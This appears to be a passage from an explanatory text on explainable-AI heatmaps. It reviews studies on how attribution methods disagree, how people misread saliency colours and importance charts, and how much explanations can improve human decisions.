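Bastings and colleagues found that, in one film review, gradient length gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient×input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who wanted to know whether BERT associated actors' names with good reviews could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

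Larger comparisons, including those by You and colleagues on BERT and by Krishna and colleagues on tables and text, also found that heatmap methods disagree. Arends and colleagues measured disagreement on heartbeat recordings with 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses. Correlations between methods from different families were uniformly low. Among methods that compare the input with a baseline, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Even the same method gave different heatmaps for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with average correlations from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the networks, because equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a heartbeat.

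Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are correct either. On BERT, gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline found the planted words equally often on all nine combinations of dataset and clue. When a short review contained a single planted word, both missed it 71% of the time.

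## Can people read these heatmaps?

A faithful heatmap can still mislead its reader. For example, a loan applicant may take a correct score of −1 for income to mean that earning more would hurt their application. Deletion tests and planted signals can't detect this kind of mistake, so experiments with people are needed. Some of these experiments measure whether people read a score correctly, others which explanations they like, and others whether the explanations help them make better decisions.

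### Long words look more important

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can read a score from its colour. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with a stronger red behind higher-scoring words. They asked the crowdworkers to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so a word's length or meaning gave no clue to its score.

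Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But several other things also influenced them:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise probably occurs because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Other colours.** The same shade seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker.
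- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, apparently because people mixed up what mattered to the model with what would matter to them.
- **Practice.** Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

One participant gave a red full stop only 3 points because they saw no reason why punctuation would matter. This mistake is worrying because a heatmap should help people discover when a model relies on punctuation.

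A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice. A third, with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores, confirmed the effects of word length and the other colours. The analysis expresses the effects on an abstract scale instead of in rating points, so their practical importance is hard to judge.

The third study also tested two corrections. Bar charts, which give every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. The other correction lightened words that people would probably overrate and darkened those they would underrate, based on the first study's results. It removed the drift over time but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. Most of the other effects remained with both corrections.

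In a study with 100 people and 150 Wikipedia sentences, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*). With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, however, the word to the right within a phrase could shift the rating in either direction. These results don't point to a simple correction, although scoring "New York" as one unit would avoid the problem within that phrase.

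### Seven ways to colour a signal

Text heatmaps can colour the background behind each word, but a signal is usually drawn as a thin line, so designers have to decide where to show the scores. Schlegel and Keim reviewed the main ways to do this.

| Drawing | How it shows the scores | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured points | Circles of varying colour replace the line | Later circles cover earlier ones |
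| Coloured line | The line changes from white to red | Pale stretches are hard to see |
| Coloured background | Stripes of colour behind the line | The colour overwhelms the line, and non-experts need time to read it |
| Separate strip | A row of coloured cells without the signal | The reader can't see which shape the model responded to |
| Second line plot | A curve of the scores in its own panel | It is hard to match a point on one curve to the other |
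| Band of varying width | A band around the line, wider and more strongly coloured where scores are high | It may overlap itself on a jagged signal or look like a margin of error |
| Bars above and below the line | Each variable's contribution to a forecast | It doesn't work for a single variable |

Schlegel and Keim like the band because its width draws attention to the most relevant parts while the others stay visible. They don't discuss the faults listed here, which are likely but untested. Colour also matters. They found a strip that ran from light blue to orange, with black for zero, harder to read than the others.

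These judgements come from two visualisation researchers in 2021, not from tests with readers. A better drawing also can't help much when the scores jump from high to low between neighbouring readings.

### Examples instead of colours

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared heatmaps with explanations that show the training examples the network treats as most similar to the input. For each question, participants saw an input, the predicted class and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. The study collected 4,970 answers from 455 people, who did not need any knowledge of machine learning to take part.

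The table shows the percentage of times people chose each method when it was one of the two options. The margins of error are between 2.5 and 5.3 points. Anchor explains a prediction with an if–then rule, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
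| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Gradient map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |

In a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, people preferred explanations that showed similar training examples for every type of data except text. Words are already meaningful units, and LIME marked each one with a sentiment that usually made sense, while the most similar training tweets could seem unrelated to the one being explained. The researchers left out tables because people usually model them with methods that are easier to interpret.

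People can prefer an explanation without understanding the model, and Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results don't show that any method is superior. Most participants couldn't read a heartbeat recording, but anyone can see that two recordings look alike. Heatmaps may also have lost votes because some highlighted silence in an audio recording or the flat part of a heartbeat, which looks wrong but may be what the network used. The study tested small convolutional networks, so the results may not carry over to current models, particularly for text.

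### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Schlegel and Keim recommend giving non-experts **counterfactuals**, which are slightly altered inputs that get a different prediction, and keeping attributions for experts in the field the data come from. For a heartbeat classified as abnormal, a counterfactual might be the same recording with a lower spike, which the model classifies as normal.

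Suppose the example neuron's output of 5 at (2, 1) means "abnormal", and an output of 4 or less means "normal". The nearest normal point is (1.7, 1.1). If only one input may change, x₁ must fall to 1.67 or x₂ must double to 2. Counterfactuals are easy to state in the units of the data, but the answer depends on which changes count as small. They also don't divide the output of 5 between the inputs.

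Schlegel and Keim suggest first showing the original signal next to its counterfactuals, then letting an expert look at the attributions, change individual readings and rerun the model. They argue that counterfactuals are closer to how people explain decisions to each other. Their evidence from users is weaker, because it comes from a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues that tested real training examples, not counterfactuals. People might like counterfactuals less, since these are artificial signals and may look unrealistic.

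Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2021) combined real examples with altered signals in an interface for heartbeat recordings, described in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. The interface shows the cases most similar to a recording, then lets the user edit the recording and see how the model's output changes.

### When a written explanation wins

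*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) compared LRP heatmaps with explanations written by a language model. The task was to recognise fake product reviews. Each of 166 participants compared the two explanations for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (heatmap much better) to +2 (text much better).

The written explanations did better on all six measures. The averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for mental effort. The effects ranged from 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations, and most count as large. But all the measures except mental effort were so strongly correlated that they probably reflect one general impression.

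The comparison is also weak evidence of how well either format explains a model. The language model was told to judge the review itself and give reasons that people find natural, not to describe how the classifier worked. In a second instruction, it was told to give a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so high ratings for trust are unsurprising. In one explanation, it called it a contradiction that a reviewer had bought a toy for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday. This explanation is easy to understand, but a parent could well have done both.

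Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test faithfulness or changes in behaviour. They also chose a task that doesn't suit heatmaps, because real and fake reviews use much the same words. Several participants asked for a short text combined with a few highlighted words.

Other recent studies also rely on opinions. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles and rated how helpful the highlighted words were. In *CafGa* (2025), experts chose the most helpful of three text attributions, one made by a person and two by software. Ratings like these can help people design a display, but they can't show whether people make better decisions with it.

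### Data scientists and importance charts

Professional training doesn't prevent misreadings. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a table of incomes, a trained model and charts of each column's contribution. Some used SHAP charts for a tree model, and the others used charts for a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate function for each column.

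Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

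A survey asked 197 data scientists what the axes meant. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, 16.4% were partly right, 23.4% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% didn't understand it. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

About half of the participants saw charts with rearranged column names, so the least important columns appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all participants considered the model ready. Those with more experience in machine learning were more sceptical.

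People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. The two tools differed in their models, chart designs and scores, so the study can't establish which of these caused the difference in accuracy. The software also dates from 2020, and newer charts may be clearer. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused other explanation tools or trusted them too much.

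### Do people make better decisions?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of decisions people made with help from AI. About half of the studies provided an explanation, and this did not significantly improve the decisions. The result covers many kinds of explanation, not just heatmaps.

A null result can mean that the explanation was poor or that there was little to gain. To tell which, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate the largest possible improvement before anyone runs a user study. Suppose a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds a disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for not doing one. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else, the best policy is never to biopsy, which scores 0.5.

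Suppose an X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. Doing biopsies only in the first group scores 0.7 there and 0.5 in the other, or 0.6 overall. That is at most 0.1 better than deciding without the X-ray. If doctors already score 0.58 without an explanation, a perfect explanation can add only 0.02, which a small study would probably miss. For a similar decision based on real hospital records and chest X-rays, the largest possible gain was about 0.12.

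Software computes an explanation from the input and the prediction alone, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both would gain nothing from it. A heatmap can help only by drawing a person's attention to something they would otherwise miss or misjudge.
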